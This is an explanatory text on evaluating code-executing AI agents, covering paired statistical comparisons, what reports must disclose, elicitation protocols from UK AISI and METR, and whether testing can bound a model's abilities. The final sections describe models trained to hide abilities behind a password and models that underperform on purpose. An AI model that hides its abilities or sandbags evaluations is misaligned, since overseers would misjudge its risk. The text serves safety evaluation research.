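In the top row, code never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In the bottom row, code changes the outcome on more than two thirds of the items, and the gain could be due to chance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing results item by item because matched differences usually leave less uncertainty than two separate averages.

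Even a paired test can be inconclusive if it is small. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, ran two complete agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on the same 100 prompts. OpenClaw completed 31 per cent and NanoBot 25 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −3 to 15 percentage points, so the result does not establish which agent completes more tasks.

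### What the interval leaves out

The interval from 2.8 to 15.2 accounts for chance in which 200 items the evaluator drew and for ordinary variation between runs. It does not show how many of the 42 changes would recur. Some items would change if the model attempted them twice in text, so it would be wrong to say that code made 30 particular problems solvable. A second text run would show how much change to expect without code.

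The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 items came from 50 templates with four sets of numbers each, and the four versions nearly always had the same outcome, the test would contain little more information than 50 independent items. The interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly −3.5 to 21.5 points.

The calculation also leaves out some sources of uncertainty. The test used one model, one prompt and one scaffold, and another scaffold might turn the gain into a loss. A wrong answer key, a change to the model or a different kind of task could also alter the result. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance. For example, performance on these 200 items is different from performance on all similar items, which is harder to estimate.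 The interval here applies only to performance on all similar items.

### What a report must state

Readers often can't tell why two scores for the same model differ. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after seeing papers report different scores for the same model name on the same benchmark. The scaffold, the sampling settings, the choice of tasks or the version of the grader could each have caused the difference, and many papers did not include enough detail to determine which did.

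For a code-executing agent, a report needs at least the following:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | A provider can update the model behind a name, and more reasoning can raise the score without any tool |
| Scaffold and version | A different parser, memory or stopping rule can change the result |
| Tools | A search engine can supply a formula or even the answer, so its benefit is different from that of an interpreter |
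| Libraries and their versions | An internal rate of return takes one line with a financial library, but without one the model must write a method for finding it |
| Limits on turns, tokens, time and printed output | A wrong answer may mean that the run was cut short |
| Prompts and worked examples | A different choice of examples can change the score greatly, as it did for DeepSeek V3 with CodeAdapt |
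| Retries and how the final answer was chosen | If any one of several attempts can earn the mark, the score is pass@k rather than accuracy |
| Failed runs, and whether the score counts them | Leaving out crashes can turn a small gain into a large one |
| Cost in tokens, money and time | A reader needs it to judge whether the gain is worth paying for, or whether more reasoning in text would do as well |
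| Results for each item and run | Without them, nobody else can calculate the paired interval or see whether failures recur |

How an evaluator handles sandbox failures can change the main result. Suppose the sandbox crashed on 10 of the 12 items that the model solved only without code. If the evaluator drops those 10 items from both conditions, the gain from code rises from 18 items in 200 (9.0 percentage points) to 28 in 190 (14.7 points). The higher figure may be a fair estimate of what the model can do with a working sandbox, but a customer whose product crashes that often will get the lower one. The evaluator should report both figures and the number of crashes.

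Even a careful comparison is harder to interpret without complete records. Salman and colleagues' main records identified the two agents by product name but lacked complete version numbers, model settings and details of individual attempts. In a smaller set of 23 prompts with fuller records, both agents completed 26 per cent. Some outcomes disagreed with the main set, and the missing details make it harder to find out why.

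Official guidance on these matters is recent and still incomplete for agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results for both models and agents. The Princeton researchers endorsed the draft's proposal to release transcripts and asked for variation between runs to be reported alongside results for each item. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, completed its own guidance but left out agent evaluations because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffold design and sandboxes. It referred evaluators to NIST's draft and METR's example protocol, among others.

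### Elicitation in safety evaluation

Elicitation means the prompts, examples, tools and budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation of a dangerous ability can make a model look safer than it is. If a company underrates a spreadsheet assistant, it loses some useful work, but a developer that underrates a model's ability to plan a cyberattack may release it without the safeguards it needs.

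The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts a Python interpreter, command lines, better prompts and agent scaffolds among its elicitation methods. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Testing the bare model could therefore miss an ability that a skilled user could bring out with an ordinary scaffold. Under the protocol, evaluators set a baseline, run a pilot, avoid leaks between practice and test data, fix obvious failures and record both positive and negative results.

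METR (2024) goes further into what to do with a failed run. Its guidelines call for the best available scaffold, with at least written reasoning, a command line whose output the model can see, and a way to manage long tasks. Evaluators improve the agent on a practice set and then run it on a separate test set. They treat the remaining failures according to cause:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, such as a prompt that gives the wrong syntax for a tool. Evaluators repair it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
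- A real failure has no obvious fix, such as a mistake about a difficult technical concept. If work on the practice set does not remove it, it counts against the model.
- A trade-off has an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on others. Evaluators can correct it during the test, or try to fix it on the practice set and count any that remain.

METR classes difficulty with mental arithmetic as a real failure when the task leaves no alternative, but as a trade-off when the model could have used code. The same wrong sum can therefore count as a limit of the model in a text-only test and as a correctable habit in an agent test.

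Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, and on another 35 the scaffold loses the output of the model's code. Reporting 20 per cent would treat a software fault as a lack of ability. Counting all 35 as successes would give 55 per cent, which is probably too high, because the model would have failed some of them anyway. Repairing the scaffold and rerunning the 35 tasks gives a better estimate than either figure.

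Finding such faults requires reading many transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from safety tests and highlighted refusals and faulty tool use as problems with test quality. A refusal can hide an ability, as lost output can, since METR expects a small amount of further training to remove the refusal.

METR also tries to stop evaluators from using their discretion to make a model look safe. It treats a significant drop in the score from excluding or rerunning tasks as evidence of gaming. The final report must explain every imperfect test run, and the evaluators must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to achieve such an improvement.

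These rules are based more on experience than on experiments. In 2024, METR described them as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* adds that the method can underestimate a model if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure, and overestimate it if evaluators excuse real failures.

### Can testing establish an upper bound?

A sceptic can object that no finite set of scaffolds shows the most a model can do. If *A*(*s*) is the model's true accuracy in scaffold *s*, then:

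$$\max_{s\,\in\,\text{tested}} A(s) \;\le\; \max_{s\,\in\,\text{possible}} A(s)$$

Testing more scaffolds can raise the best measured score, but it can't show that this is the highest score the model could reach. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, people have found hidden abilities in models many times, sometimes long after release.

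The objection is correct about every possible scaffold, but a safety decision can often rest on a narrower claim. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes replacing the feared user with a "bounding adversary", a tester at least as capable of drawing out the dangerous ability. If expert testers with more time, money and access than a likely attacker all fail, the attacker will probably fail too. This argument depends on knowing who the attackers are and what resources they have. It weakens once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then keep working on the model for years.

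Evaluators can also check whether further work on the scaffold still improves the score. METR did this for two models by comparing Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given chance of success, and repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7 per cent of the samples, while GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's more elaborate Triframe scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the companies had optimised their scaffolds for their own models.

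This result makes it less likely that METR missed a large and easy improvement, but it does not rule one out. METR describes its versions of the two products as rough. Both products mainly serve people who check in on the work, but the test ran without anyone to consult. In several runs on a task that limited the number of queries to a function, Opus used up most of its queries in a script that did not print the results. A better prompt might prevent this mistake.

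A third reply is to test the elicitation methods. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Because each model's abilities were known, the paper could measure how much a method missed. A method that fails on these models should not be trusted to show that a real model lacks an ability. Success is weaker evidence about a method, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one that arose in ordinary training.

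Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task, can bring out abilities that prompts and scaffolds miss, but the resulting score may still understate what the model can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do better with strategies unlike those in human examples, or might need far more examples than the evaluators have. The model might also underperform on purpose, which is why Redwood Research proposes a separate substitute for models that evaluators do not trust.

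The objection therefore applies more to claims that a model lacks an ability than to claims that it has one. A single valid run can show that a model can complete a dangerous calculation. To support a claim that the model cannot, an evaluator can report the highest score, the scaffolds and budgets tried, and whether a second team improved on that score. The developer can then set its safety threshold above the highest score, with a wider margin if the last few improvements to the scaffold still produced large gains.
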